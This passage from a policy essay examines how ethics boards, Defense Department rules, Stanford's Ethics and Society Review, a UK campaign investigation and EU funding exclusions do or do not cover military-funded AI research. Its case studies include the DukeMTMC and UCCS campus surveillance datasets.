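A real board reasoned similarly about a more sensitive collection. Vice's *Facial recognition researcher left a trans database exposed for years* describes a face dataset that Karl Ricanek of the University of North Carolina Wilmington built from images of transgender people without their permission. The university's board said that it had not required an application because the study "involved the analysis of images taken from a public social media website". The board treated public access to the images as reason enough not to require one, regardless of how the people in them had expected strangers to use them.

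The labelling study is the hardest of the three to classify, because its status depends on the words "about whom". A worker who draws a box around a truck gives the researchers information about the truck, but one who marks a strike as acceptable gives them information about her own values. The benchmark is made of those values, so she is better classed as a subject. A team that calls its workers annotators could still argue that it has only hired people to build a dataset. In practice, the researchers make the first judgement, since they decide whether to approach the board.

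Changes in technology could shift some of these boundaries. The agencies that share the rule must reconsider what "identifiable" means at least every four years and list the techniques that generate identifiable private information. Face recognition is an obvious candidate for the list because it can name the people in a picture of a crowd. But adding it would make little difference to the image test, since a photograph taken in a public street would be no more private than before.

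### Is it exempt?

Some research on human subjects is exempt from most of the rule. Of the eight exempt categories, three matter most for AI testing.

Surveys, interviews and the observation of public behaviour, including on video, are exempt if the researchers record the information so that nobody can readily identify the subjects, or if disclosing it would not reasonably expose the subjects to legal trouble or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation. If neither condition holds, the study can still be exempt after a "limited" review, in which a board checks only the arrangements for privacy and confidentiality.

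"Benign behavioral interventions" are also exempt if they meet similar conditions on identity and disclosure. They must be brief, harmless and painless, and the subjects must be adults who agree beforehand. One of the rule's examples is an online game. The third exempt category is the reuse of identifiable private information that is publicly available, or that researchers record without identities and promise not to re-identify.

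The labelling study is a survey, so it would be exempt if the team kept no names or account numbers. Unlike the exemption for behavioural interventions, the survey exemption does not require the questions to be harmless or inoffensive, so the study would still be exempt even if workers could spend a day reading about dead children.

The image test would be exempt even if a cautious board decided that some of the photographs were private, because they are publicly available.

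The reservist trial probably needs approval, even though it might take an hour and hurt nobody. The planted errors are a form of deception, so the exemption for benign interventions applies only if the reservists agree in advance to be misled or left uninformed about the study's nature or purpose. Reservists who have agreed to that will probably check the advice more carefully, which would spoil the measurement. If the risk is minimal and the study fits a published list, one experienced board member can approve it without a meeting, but only the full board can reject it.

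Of the three projects for the Army, the board would probably review only the one in which soldiers take part in person. The other two are arguably more closely connected to weapons. The image test improves a detector that could guide a weapon, and the labelling study helps decide which strikes a machine should treat as acceptable.

### What may the board weigh?

A board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest must stand aside. The board can approve a study, demand changes or reject it. It can also send someone to watch the research, and it can suspend its approval if the researchers break its conditions or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. University officials can overrule an approval but not a rejection. The funder has no right to a seat on the board, but the board belongs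 to the university that receives the grant, and the rule on conflicts covers the interests of individual members, not those of the university.

Before approving a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects, chosen the subjects fairly, and arranged for proper consent and privacy. It must also find that the risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits. Under section 46.111(a)(2), the board "should not consider" long-range effects, meaning what might happen when people later use the findings, when it assesses those risks. The rule's example is the effect of research on public policy.

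In the reservist trial, the board could ask whether a reservist who followed bad advice might suffer if a commanding officer saw the results, and how long the researchers will keep the recordings. Its risk assessment should not include the chance that the Army will use the findings to design a targeting assistant that soldiers trust too much.

The limit on considering long-range effects excludes possible harms but can let in possible benefits. The board weighs "the importance of the knowledge that may reasonably be expected to result", so it can give a study credit when a researcher argues that learning how soldiers over-trust machines will one day save lives. If a board member replies that the same knowledge may one day lead to deaths, the board should not count that as a risk, because it is a long-range effect. A strict reader could take "importance" to mean only scientific importance,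 which would treat benefits and harms alike, but applicants for military money usually have practical uses in mind, and their funders certainly do.

There are decent reasons for barring ethics boards from rejecting research because of its expected consequences. A board whose members know about consent forms and clinical risk has no special ability to predict what an army will buy. With a veto, a majority at one meeting could block studies of policing or abortion because they disliked where the findings might lead. Research subjects also need someone whose job is to think about them, and that job gets harder if the same board has to settle the ethics of autonomous weapons.

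These are good reasons for someone other than the ethics board to review how research will be used, but much weaker reasons for having no one review it. Stanford has set up a separate review of effects on society, but the Common Rule does not require one.

The word "should" leaves a board a little discretion. But a board that rejects a study must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond, and a rejection based mainly on weapons the research might contribute to would be hard to defend.

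The board has more scope to act through its rules on consent. It may require researchers to tell subjects more than the standard list if the information would "meaningfully add" to the protection of their rights and welfare. If the labelling study came before it, the board could insist that workers be told that the Army is paying and that their answers may help to grade weapons. Workers could then judge the weapon for themselves, without the board having to judge it, and some would decline the job. University officials have more freedom than the board, because the limit on considering long-range effects applies only to the board. A university president who thinks a study will help build something terrible can turn it down even after the board has approved it.

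### What the Defense Department adds

The Defense Department sets extra requirements in its Instruction 3216.02. The newest version is Change 2, effective 25 July 2025, according to Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 2-2-A*. The Department of the Air Force's *Protection of Human Subjects and Adherence to Ethical Standards* (2024) reprints Change 1, from June 2022, word for word and adds the Air Force's own rules in bold.

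The instruction applies to research in any budget category and any country, whether or not the work is secret. A 6.1 label may free a project from most limits on publication, but it doesn't exempt the project from this instruction. Duke University Health System's *Research Supported by a Department of Defense (DoD) Component* (2026) also treats a study as involving the department if department employees collaborate on it, or if researchers use department facilities or deliberately recruit department personnel. On that reading, a trial with serving reservists could count even if a charity paid for it.

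The main addition is a second reviewer, the Defense Department's Human Research Protection Official (HRPO). Under the University of Nevada, Reno's *Department of Defense (DoD) Regulations for Human Research*, decisions by the university's board or research integrity office need the HRPO's agreement. Florida Atlantic University's *Investigator Guidance Additional DoD Obligations* (2022) sets a 30-day limit for reporting to the HRPO any serious or continuing breaches, significant changes that the board has approved, continuing review results, a change of board, and any federal investigation of the university's system for protecting subjects. The department's central office for human research, which ranks above the HRPO, can halt a study.

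The HRPO improves the information and authority behind a review, because an official outside the university reads the file and the study needs that official's agreement as well as the board's. The official is only partly independent, however. He or she does not depend on the university's grant income and may notice problems that a friendly board has let pass, but works for the funder.

Defence-supported studies also need a scientific review, and at Nevada substantive changes must go through one before the board sees them. The review mainly helps by informing the board, since a badly designed trial exposes volunteers to risk and teaches nobody anything. In 2024 the Air Force extended scientific review to exempt studies. The labelling study would therefore need one if the Air Force funded it, but could avoid one under the Common Rule alone. The Air Force also added a section on artificial intelligence,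 but all its additions apply only to research on people or on large-scale genomic data, so they would not cover the image test.

Service members need protection from their superiors as well as from researchers. A reservist may not feel free to refuse a study that a sergeant recommends, and the same goes for officer cadets, whom Australian researchers have surveyed about autonomous systems. The instruction bars superiors from influencing a subordinate's decision to take part and from being present when researchers recruit those they supervise. If researchers recruit a group for a study with more than minimal risk, an ombudsman with no connection to the study must be present. Of the four tests, this one does the most for independence, though it protects the volunteer's independence more than the board's.

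Classifying a study does not remove the need for review. The instruction has a section on classified research, and University of Nevada, Reno requires any such study that is not exempt to follow it. Otherwise, classifying a study might be the simplest way to avoid a board. But board members can judge only what they have clearance to read, and nobody outside can check whether they judged well.

None of this widens what reviewers may consider, because the department follows Part 219, which has the same sentence on long-range effects. A study of a weapon's operators can pass a scientific panel, a university board and an HRPO without any of them having to ask what the weapon is for.

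Britain's Ministry of Defence Research Ethics Committee (MODREC) reviews research on people that the ministry carries out, funds or sponsors, after scientific reviewers have looked at the design. The ministry's own committee is central to the British process, whereas in the United States a board outside the military makes the main decision and a defence official then checks it. MODREC probably understands military life better than a typical university board does. But it is less independent, even with outside members, because the ministry that wants the research also runs the committee. Its remit is also limited to research on human participants, so it would not normally review a test on downloaded photographs.

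### The Duke recordings

DukeMTMC, a collection of video from Duke University, shows what can happen after a board approves a study. MTMC stands for "multi-target, multi-camera", the task of following several people from one camera to the next. Researchers at Duke and the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia published the collection in 2016, together with measures for scoring tracking software. It was a benchmark of reliability, of a kind that much safety testing depends on, although they would not have called it safety research.

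*A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019), in the student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle, gives the fullest account. On one day in March 2014, eight cameras around the campus each recorded 85 minutes of video while students walked between classes, producing more than two million frames showing about 2,000 people. The newspaper reported that the US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation had paid for the study. Adam Harvey, who traces the use of surveillance datasets, names the Army Research Laboratory as a supporter in *Duke MTMC Dataset* (Harvey, 2021). These accounts are compatible because the office is part of the laboratory. Harvey also found that the number of people is uncertain, since the original paper mentions 2,700 and the files identify 1,812.

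Duke's ethics board approved a study that would take place in a "defined indoor space" and share its data with other researchers only on request. The team instead filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. One of the researchers, Ergys Ristani, said that they had put up posters around the area and that nobody had asked to be left out. People who notice a poster can take another route, but they don't learn from it that a company in another country may train software on their gait.

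The board had the authority to prevent this but lacked the information. It could have sent an observer, but boards normally rely on researchers to report changes, and this team did not report the ones that mattered. Duke investigated only after press coverage, five years after the filming. The HRPO's 30-day reports would not have helped much, because they cover changes a board has approved and breaches already discovered. Under the current Common Rule, even the yearly review normally stops once only data analysis remains, so a board may hear little while researchers are deciding how to share their files.

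Filming students outdoors might not have needed full approval if the team had proposed it from the start. Michael Schoenfeld, a Duke vice president, told The Duke Chronicle that outdoor parts of the campus are public spaces where anyone may take a picture (*You asked about the Duke data set study*, 2019). On that view, the filming looks like observation of public behaviour, which can be exempt. The researchers' clearest wrong was breaking the terms they had agreed to. This is serious, but it is different from a finding that nobody should film 2,000 students for an Army-funded tracking benchmark.

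Duke took the website down on 25 April 2019, after the data had spread widely. Harvey and the technologist Jules LaPlace had verified 143 citations by researchers in China, 47.8 per cent of the world total, and 57 in the United States. The users included two Chinese military academies and several companies that sold face recognition to Chinese police, who had used such technology to track the Uyghur minority. According to Harvey, the US Department of Homeland Security also supported or carried out work with the data. Carlo Tomasi, the professor in charge, apologised and took full responsibility. He said he had never worked on face recognition and had wanted to study how objects move in video, "whether they are people, cars, fish or other".

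The best measurements of how the data was used after its withdrawal come from three Princeton researchers, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan. In an early count, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, they found at least 135 papers that used the data and were published after the withdrawal. They dated the withdrawal to June 2019, not April. At least 116 of the papers used "derived" datasets, which other researchers had made by cutting up or relabelling the original. The most popular of these, DukeMTMC-ReID, consists of cropped pictures of pedestrians for software that recognises the same person on different cameras.

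Their larger study, *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021), found 1,393 papers that cited DukeMTMC or something derived from it. The researchers read a sample of 275, about a fifth, and counted 73 uses of the data in papers from 2020. If the sample was typical, there were roughly 370 uses that year, the first full year after Duke withdrew the dataset. The researchers could no longer find the original dataset, but two derived datasets containing its images were still available. The licence ruled out only commercial use, so it would not have stopped an army from using the data.

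Withdrawing a dataset can still influence people who have copies, if its makers clearly tell them to stop using it. Peng and colleagues note that DukeMTMC's makers never plainly said this, and that the explanation about the board did not appear in official channels. Six years later, *Multi Camera Connected Vision System with Multi View Analytics* (2025), a survey of the field, still called DukeMTMC a "cornerstone" for evaluating pedestrian tracking.

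### The Colorado Springs photographs

At about the same time, a laboratory at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs (UCCS) collected similar pictures with much less trouble from its board. Terrance Boult, a professor there, put a camera with a long lens at an office window and photographed people on a path below. The US Navy funded the work to improve face recognition at long range, where the air blurs the image, according to KUNC's *Study on Colorado Springs campus took secret pictures* (2019). *UnConstrained College Students Dataset* (Harvey, 2021) also lists support from the intelligence research agency IARPA and Special Operations Command. Biometric Update's trade-press report *UCCS facial recognition dataset creator says research succeeded and privacy concerns misplaced* puts the whole government project at $3.3 million.

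*Unconstrained Face Detection and Open-Set Face Recognition Challenge* (Günther, Hu and colleagues, 2017) reports that the camera took one picture a second on 20 days between February 2012 and September 2013, from 100 to 150 metres away. By 2017 the collection had more than 70,000 faces, and the laboratory had sorted many of them into 1,732 identities. Much of the data's value came from the fact that the people in the pictures did not know about the camera and so, like people under surveillance, did not pose.

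The photographs did provide a useful warning about face recognition. In the 2017 contest, software had to pick out known people from a crowd of strangers. With 1,000 false identifications allowed, the best system correctly identified 2,892 of 12,636 known faces, or about 23 per cent. Günther and colleagues called recognition of this kind weak. A police force or an army considering buying such a system ought to want that figure, which would have been higher if the test had used posed portraits.

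The campus board had classed the collection as exempt. In UCCS's *Addressing concerns from the non research community*, the laboratory explains that it observed people in a public space, where they had no expectation of privacy, and did not interact with them. The exemption, numbered 07-084, dates from the laboratory's first application for funding. If the first two digits are the year, the board made its decision about five years before the laboratory took the first picture. The later paper *Watchlist Challenge* (Kasım, Boult and colleagues, 2024) describes the collection as "covered by IRB approval". This is misleading, because approval requires a board to find that a study's risks are reasonable and its arrangements for consent and privacy adequate, whereas an exemption only requires it to find that the study fits a category.

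Whether the people were identifiable is debatable. The laboratory had no names. It offers to delete images of anyone who asks, but the person must send a picture for it to match. It warns that the software would miss many blurred images, which someone would then have to check by hand. The files also contained the time of each photograph. According to an earlier paper from the laboratory, quoted by Harvey, a student with a 12.30 class on Mondays and Wednesdays would appear on almost all of those days. Anyone who knew a student's timetable could have narrowed the search considerably.

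The dataset went offline in April 2019, the same month as Duke's. Denver7's *CU Colorado Springs students secretly photographed for government backed facial recognition research* reported that the public could download it from 2016, but the laboratory says that users always had to accept a restricted licence and that no US government agency ever downloaded it. Harvey found at least four papers that used the data, including work from Beihang University, which does research for China's military. A researcher with ties to a foreign military could accept a licence, so the laboratory may be right about access and still have had little control over how the data was used.

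The laboratory withdrew the data for a technical reason. The times in the files made it easier to guess which faces matched, so a contest using the data was no longer fair. In 2024, the organisers of a new contest removed the times and re-released the photographs, with corrected labels and more than 85,000 faces. The University of Zurich's *UCCS Watchlist Challenge* invited academic and commercial teams to take part. A later version of the terms, the University of Zurich's *UCCS Database License Agreement*, allows use of the data with an acknowledgement.

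Duke's researchers lost their dataset because they broke the strict terms they had accepted. The Colorado researchers had no comparable terms to break, although they photographed people secretly on 20 days, whereas Duke's team filmed on one day with posters up. A team that wants to keep its data is therefore better off seeking an exemption than a narrow approval. This is a poor incentive in a system meant to protect the people being photographed.

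## Can a broader ethics review cover military use?

The Common Rule directs ethics boards to exclude long-range effects from their risk assessments, so a university that wants to review possible military uses of its research has to create that review itself. Stanford University has had a broader review, the Ethics and Society Review, since 2020. It considers harm to society, covers projects with no human subjects, and can hold up a grant until the researchers respond. Stanford built it for university-funded AI research, so it is unclear whether it would work for a Pentagon contract.

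### How Stanford's review works

The review's founders needed some hold over researchers, and they chose money. As Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR*, most AI research at Stanford never goes before an ethics board, but researchers are often looking for funds. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which runs grant competitions within the university, agreed not to release a grant until the review of that project was complete. The process has five steps:

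1. Applicants attach a statement of a page or more to their proposal. It names the risks to the society where the results will be used, to vulnerable groups within it, and to the rest of the world. It also has to say what principles would reduce those risks and how the project's design follows them.
2. HAI judges the proposals on merit and passes on the ones it would like to fund.
3. At least two professors read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a different field. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5. The researchers see the comments but not the score.
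4. The panel meets to discuss the proposals that worry it most. It clears the others straight away and asks the remaining researchers to respond, sometimes over several rounds.
5. The panel recommends for or against funding, and HAI makes the final decision.

The demand for principles and design choices arose because early applicants tended to name a danger and then argue that it was unlikely. Ordinary grant forms do even less to get applicants to discuss risks. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that large civilian funders, such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF), ask about a project's impact mainly in terms of public benefit, so applicants have little reason to mention harm.

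### What the evaluation found

In its first year, the panel reviewed six large grants and 35 small seed grants. It asked for a response on all six large grants and ten of the seed grants, and eventually supported all 41. These figures therefore don't show what HAI would do if the panel declined to support a grant.

On 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panellists raised an ethical issue that the applicants had not mentioned. This is the evaluation's most solid result because it comes from the documents themselves, and a second person who independently classified some of them got nearly the same results.

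The evidence that the review changed research is weaker. Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants and heard back from 23 projects. Of the respondents, 58 per cent said the review had influenced their project's design. All were willing to go through it again, although 37 per cent of those the panel had cleared straight away would do so only if they had to. Only four of the 16 grantees in follow-up interviews could name something they had changed. One of them, an engineer working on buildings and well-being, had made privacy the guiding question of the research.

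The survey had no comparison group and no earlier measure of the researchers' attitudes. Some had applied to HAI because they liked the idea of the review. The survey also left out the six large grants, where the panel had always wanted more. Of the respondents, 73 per cent thought the review made public criticism of their project less likely, which gives researchers a good reason to like it whether or not it protects anyone else.

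Bernstein, Levi and colleagues published a peer-reviewed account of the review, *Ethics and society review*, in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in December 2021. The review has continued since then, and Waeiss, Huang and colleagues draw on five years of running it in *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*, which urges the NSF to encourage similar reflection among its applicants. According to UIDP's *Contemporary Concerns* (2024), the NSF had asked for advice because the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research, directs it to consider ethical, social, safety and security issues when it judges proposals. The NSF is a civilian agency, so this instruction does not bind the Pentagon.

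Five years is long enough to show that a university can keep such a review going. It is harder to establish whether ethics reviews improve research, even where there are many more cases, as at AI conferences, which have reviewed the ethics of submitted papers for several years. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021 and accepted several others on conditions, and that the organisers of ICLR screened 190 flagged papers in 2023. It also notes that earlier studies of these reviews did not examine whether they shape research. Conference review is also poorly suited to catching military work, because reviewers see a project only when the work is finished, and never see one that the funder keeps from being published.

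### If the Pentagon held the money

Stanford's panel has considered possible military use, at least by foreign governments. Earth scientists and computer scientists wanted to support work on sustainability by building AI models for remote sensing, which usually means interpreting satellite images. The researchers acknowledged that armed forces and intelligence agencies in authoritarian states might use the models for mass surveillance, but argued that such states already had the data to build their own. They promised to work only on sustainability. The panellists replied that naming a malicious use does nothing to prevent it, and questioned the assumption that such states would prefer other data. The panel cleared the project without asking for a response.

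Bernstein and colleagues count cases like this as "dual use", meaning that someone might co-opt a technology for nefarious purposes. Ten of the 35 seed applicants raised such a risk, and panellists raised it on eight proposals. The label does not fit a Pentagon contract, because the military does not co-opt research by using what it paid for. The panel would have to judge the intended use itself, and professors who agree about mass surveillance in a dictatorship may well disagree about use by the US Army.

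The Pentagon could in principle accept the same arrangement as HAI. It would have to let a university panel influence its awards, allow extra time for the review, and let the panel contact likely winners before they were told the result. It is unlikely to agree to this, given that it has set up a board to waive its own testing requirements.

A university could still act alone by refusing to sign an award until its own panel had finished its review. Timing need not be an obstacle, since at least six months passed between the deadline for ASIMOV proposals and CoVar's contract. But the university would face much more pressure to approve projects than HAI does at Stanford. HAI can give a rejected project's money to another Stanford team, while a Pentagon award that a university turns down probably goes to a competitor. The panel would therefore work for an institution that wanted the Pentagon's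 money, even though the panel itself would be independent of the Pentagon.

Military-funded researchers would also find it harder to keep the promises that satisfied Stanford's panel. Researchers in medicine and electrical engineering wanted to measure stress at work noninvasively, and the panel worried about oppressive employers and governments. It approved the project after the team promised to explain, in every resulting paper, how the design protected privacy and why that mattered. An ASIMOV contractor could not safely make the same promise, because DARPA expected to require its permission before anyone published results. The University of Pennsylvania, which joined through Kitware, might also have needed its main contractor's consent.

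A university panel could still be useful for military work. It would cover projects that an ethics board would never see, such as an image-recognition project. Before anyone signed a contract, it could ask for the right to publish. But its authority would depend on whether the university's leaders were willing to lose the contract.

### The British investigation

British universities show what happens when nobody has this job. The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, hosted by the United Nations Association – UK (UNA-UK), looked there for research that might contribute to autonomous weapons, and Griffiths, Andrés Sánchez and colleagues (2022) report the results in *Stop Killer Robots in UK Universities*.

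Between July 2021 and March 2022, student researchers searched online for projects at 12 universities and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They also interviewed staff and sent more than 15 freedom of information requests, none of which got a full answer. The campaign had picked the 13 institutions because they had relevant expertise and known links to the Ministry of Defence and arms companies, so the results do not represent British universities in general.

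The investigators found at least 65 projects and rated each one by the risk that its findings might become a "building block" of an autonomous weapon. They judged 17 to be higher risk. To earn that rating, a project was supposed to meet three conditions:

- Its purpose was to contribute to weapons, targeting, or military tactics such as swarming.
- It could increase the degree of automation in weapons.
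- The money came from a Ministry of Defence agency or from a contractor with a record of developing autonomous military technology.

The medium-risk rating covered dual-use work in fields such as robotics and sensors, and the lower-risk rating covered projects with no immediately apparent use in autonomous weapons or other military technology. A fourth rating covered projects with too little public information to judge.

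Some of the higher-risk ratings are easy to accept. EuroSWARM, at Cranfield University, received €434,000 from the European Defence Agency to work out how a swarm of drones could divide up tasks and operate independently. Other ratings depend on a project's partners. The Turing Institute and the University of Southampton were developing ways for people to supervise swarms of robots, and gave disaster response as the application. Griffiths and colleagues rated the project higher risk largely because one partner was Thales, a French defence company with its own swarming technology. Their suspicion is reasonable, but on the public record the project did not meet the first of their conditions.

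That project also shows how hard it is to separate safety work from weapons work. One of its aims was to keep operators from being overloaded and help them understand what the swarm was doing, which anyone in favor of meaningful human control should want. Another was to make it possible to deploy up to 100 robots "with minimal human oversight". The same difficulty arises with a project rated medium-risk, in which a doctoral student was developing methods for an AI agent to notice when its model of other agents is wrong, so that it can revise the model or ask for clarification. This is a standard kind of safety research, with civilian public funding, but the rating implies that it could contribute to a weapon. The rating may be right, but an ethics panel that acted on it would have to be suspicious of nearly everything that makes autonomous systems dependable.

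The total of 65 is less well supported than the 17. It includes a project at Imperial College London on detecting vehicles from drones (the main text places it in Bristol). The campaign's investigators could not establish the project's dates, partners or funding, so they put it in the "insufficient information" category. They assigned the ratings themselves and, unlike Bernstein and colleagues, give no figure for how often two people reached the same one. But they had limited time and left out basic research in areas such as quantum computing, so they may have missed projects as well as included doubtful ones. They say they are not claiming that every project contributes to weapons, and the 65 are best read as projects that deserved a closer look.

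The investigators' findings on ethics policies are much firmer, since anyone can check them by reading the policies. None of the 13 institutions mentioned autonomous weapons or military research in its research ethics policy. Cambridge has a committee that decides whether donations are acceptable on ethical or reputational grounds, but the investigators could not find out which research it had considered or how it weighed those grounds. Cranfield said it sent research to the Ministry of Defence's ethics committee "as and where appropriate", but that committee reviews research on people and would have had no obvious reason to look at a drone swarm.

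Several universities denied any involvement. Southampton said it had always refused to work on the design or development of weapons, and Cambridge protested "in the strongest terms". Strathclyde said its work involved no direct or indirect manufacture of autonomous weapons or related components, and Manchester said the same to the best of its knowledge. These denials deserve some weight, but a university would not normally manufacture weapons, and the campaign was concerned about what others might build with the research.

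Griffiths and colleagues recommend that universities add a policy on the risks of dual-use AI research to their ethics rules, and report regularly on projects that need special vigilance. Edinburgh said it intended to write a policy on autonomous weapons after its Student Council pressed it to sign a public pledge against lethal ones. A written policy would at least give staff something to cite. One Cambridge roboticist told the investigators that they did not actively support autonomous weapons but would consider working with organisations connected to such weapons if that kept their research funded.

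### Treating military money like industry money

Many universities already have rules for company-funded research. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, propose treating military funding the same way. Researchers would receive substantial ethics training, and administrators would oversee the source of the funds. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would still let universities accept some military funding, but they want each university to set clear rules on which projects it will take. They worry about AI research that leads quickly to deadlier weapons. They think defence funding for research with only diffuse military benefits, or with no connection to combat, is neither new nor a major threat to academic freedom.

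Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the measure simple to implement, and much of it is, because the offices and training courses already exist. But rules on industry funding are meant to stop a sponsor from biasing the results or damaging the university's reputation. An administrator who is used to checking whether a drug company can suppress unfavorable trial results could usefully check whether DARPA can block a paper, but has no practice in deciding whether a tracking algorithm will end up in a missile. The rules on acceptable projects would have to deal with that, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues do not draft any. Drafting them is unlikely to be simple, given that Carnegie Mellon classed an autonomous tactical vehicle as non-weapons research.

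Their own argument also shows why reviewing only whether a system is safe would be too narrow. They assume, generously, that autonomous weapons will follow basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. Even then, they argue, governments will find it politically easier to start wars if fewer of their own soldiers die, and better machine learning cannot solve this because the problem grows as the weapons improve. If they are right, a safety project that succeeds completely can still make war more likely. A reviewer cannot settle whether that risk is acceptable grant by grant, but a university could take a general position on it.

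An ethics review triggered only by military funding would miss some military-related projects. Most of the projects in the British investigation had funding from civilian bodies such as the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, often with defence companies as partners. A university that copied the proposal would need to check a project's partners as well as its funders.

The oversight office would be part of the university so, much like the Stanford panel, it would be independent of the Pentagon but not of the university's interest in income. It could have more authority than that panel because administrators can decline an award, but only if their superiors let them.

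### Reviews run by the funder

DARPA has its own way of dealing with the ethical, legal and societal implications of its work. It starts about 50 programmes a year, and its *Discussing ethical, legal, and societal implication considerations* (2024) says that all of them could raise such issues. The agency lists responsible development and dialogue with the public among the benefits of considering these issues, but also "maximizing the potential application space". This last benefit involves helping a technology find more uses, which is a different task from asking whether it should exist.

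DARPA brings in experts from medicine, science, law and ethics to help its programme managers and contractors identify and reduce problems. *Taking a deeper dive into ELSI implications of new technologies and capabilities* (DARPA, 2024) gives the example of Safe Genes, a programme run by the agency's biological technologies office. Because the experts advise throughout a programme, they can catch problems that a review before funding would miss. An adviser at regular project meetings would have had a fair chance of noticing that Duke's team was filming outdoors.

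ASIMOV's advisers were to supply "a diversity of thought outside military operational values", according to DARPA's call for proposals. They could matter most in the programme's second year, when contractors have to make their benchmarks smaller, which DARPA measures as "compactness". If a benchmark needs 100 inputs, and a version with 40 can still assess 90 per cent of the same scenarios, the compactness is 100 divided by 40, or 2.5. A higher number makes testing cheaper, but somebody has to decide which 60 inputs to drop. They might drop a measurement of how close civilians are to a target if the benchmark could still produce a score without it.

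It is unclear how much say the advisers would have. In one passage of the call, DARPA, the advisers and military operators agree on the measure during the first year. In another, the contractors and the military's testers set the target, with no mention of the advisers. When it announced the contracts, DARPA named all seven contractors but described the advisers only as a "robust advisory group of diverse stakeholders". Outsiders could not tell from this who the advisers were or whether any had reason to please DARPA. Their advice may have been excellent, but an advisory role would not let them stop the work.

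The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint EU military research and development, goes further by excluding some projects outright. Under its founding regulation, 2021/697, as adopted in April 2021, the fund may not support weapons that international law prohibits, or the development of lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility of "meaningful human control" over choosing and engaging targets in strikes against people. Other proposals go through an ethics screening before the funding agreement is signed. Applicants assess their own project, then the European Commission, helped by independent experts, looks for serious ethical problems and orders a fuller assessment where necessary. Any conditions go into the funding agreement. The Commission proposed amendments to the regulation in June 2025 to speed up defence investment, so applicants should check the latest consolidated text.

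An exclusion of this kind has more authority than anything at Stanford or DARPA, because a project that falls under it cannot lawfully get the money. But it covers less than it seems to. It applies only to strikes against humans, so a weapon designed to destroy radars or unoccupied vehicles could still be eligible. It requires that human control be possible, which might be true of a weapon even if its operators rarely had time to intervene. It exempts early warning systems and defensive countermeasures. It also bars developing a weapon but not its parts, so EuroSWARM, which produced methods for coordinating drones, would probably have passed. A programme like ASIMOV, which tests autonomous weapons without building any, probably would too.

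The Commission both runs the screening and pays for the projects, so it is not independent of the funder, although its outside experts help. The exclusion depends less on independence, because the European Parliament and the member states adopted it as law and Commission officials cannot waive it for a project they like. This makes it a better model than an advisory panel for the most dangerous work, but a poor one for safety research, where the difficult cases depend too much on their details to be settled by a list of forbidden subjects.

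### Cost, academic freedom and expertise

The workload of a university review seems manageable. Stanford's panel had fifteen professors, so each would have read about five proposals if every proposal had two readers. The researchers did not complain about writing a page, though nearly all interviewees said they would not have had time for a heavier process. Stanford HAI (2024) acknowledges administrative challenges in setting up such a review. A university with hundreds of defence contracts would need more staff, but it could concentrate on the difficult ones, as Stanford did when it cleared 25 of its 35 seed grants without asking for a response. A few days of professors' time is a small expense on a contract the size of Kitware's.

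Academic freedom is a more serious concern, because a majority is more likely to block work it dislikes when a panel may consider every effect on society. Even Stanford's panellists disagreed about how readily they should recommend rejection. The founders decided that the panel should help researchers improve their plans and oppose funding only as a last resort. This protects researchers well, but it also leaves the panel's authority untested. A university could give its panel more power at less risk to academic freedom by limiting what the panel may refuse. For instance, it might let the panel block a contract that allows the funder to suppress results, since such a contract itself threatens academic freedom, but only comment on how the research might be used.

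Most professors also know little about how armed forces choose, test and use weapons. Stanford's panel drew on nine departments, from anthropology to medicine, none of which specialises in military affairs. Applicants may be no better informed. When the British investigators spoke to researchers in relevant fields, one at Warwick wondered whether humans were involved in the final decisions of autonomous weapons, and some at University College London said they did not understand the issues well. This is a weakness in Stanford's method, which starts from the applicants' account of what might go wrong.

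Training can help somewhat. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) describes six invented research proposals, developed with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, for ethics committees to practise reviewing AI and data science. A similar set on military projects would be easy to write. Universities could also add a former weapons tester and a specialist in the law of war to the panel, as long as neither depends on the funder for work. The panel would still be unable to predict what an army will buy, but it does not need to. It can ask the applicants which military decision their results will inform and who can stop them from publishing a bad result. If they cannot answer, the university can ask the funder before signing.

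## Can public disclosure hold this research to account?

A university panel can question researchers before anyone signs a contract. Students, journalists and legislators have to work from whatever records they can get. Five things have to happen before those records can hold military-funded research to account:

1. The funder or the university records who is paying for the work.
2. People outside can obtain the record.
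3. The record describes the work well enough for a reader to tell what it is for.
4. Somebody reads it.
5. Somebody with power over the work acts on it.

### The count at Irvine

It can be hard to establish how much military funding a university receives, because the figures can vary widely depending on who counts it. At the University of California, Irvine (UCI), the research office found about 1,060 grants, subcontracts, contracts and cooperative agreements in its "DOD" category, according to *Inside UC Irvine's growing ties to defense-funded research*, a report in the student newspaper New University. The office also found 124 projects that the Defense Department funded directly. The department's technical information centre lists 79 engineering grants and 16 computer science grants to UCI since 2016, worth about $85 million in total.

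Someone who searches for Defense Department payments to UCI can expect to find at most the 124 projects. Most of the other agreements presumably reached UCI as subawards, through a company or another university that held the main award. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one counts agreements and the other counts projects, and the newspaper gives no dates for either. But this difference in counting would explain the whole gap only if the average project had eight or nine agreements.

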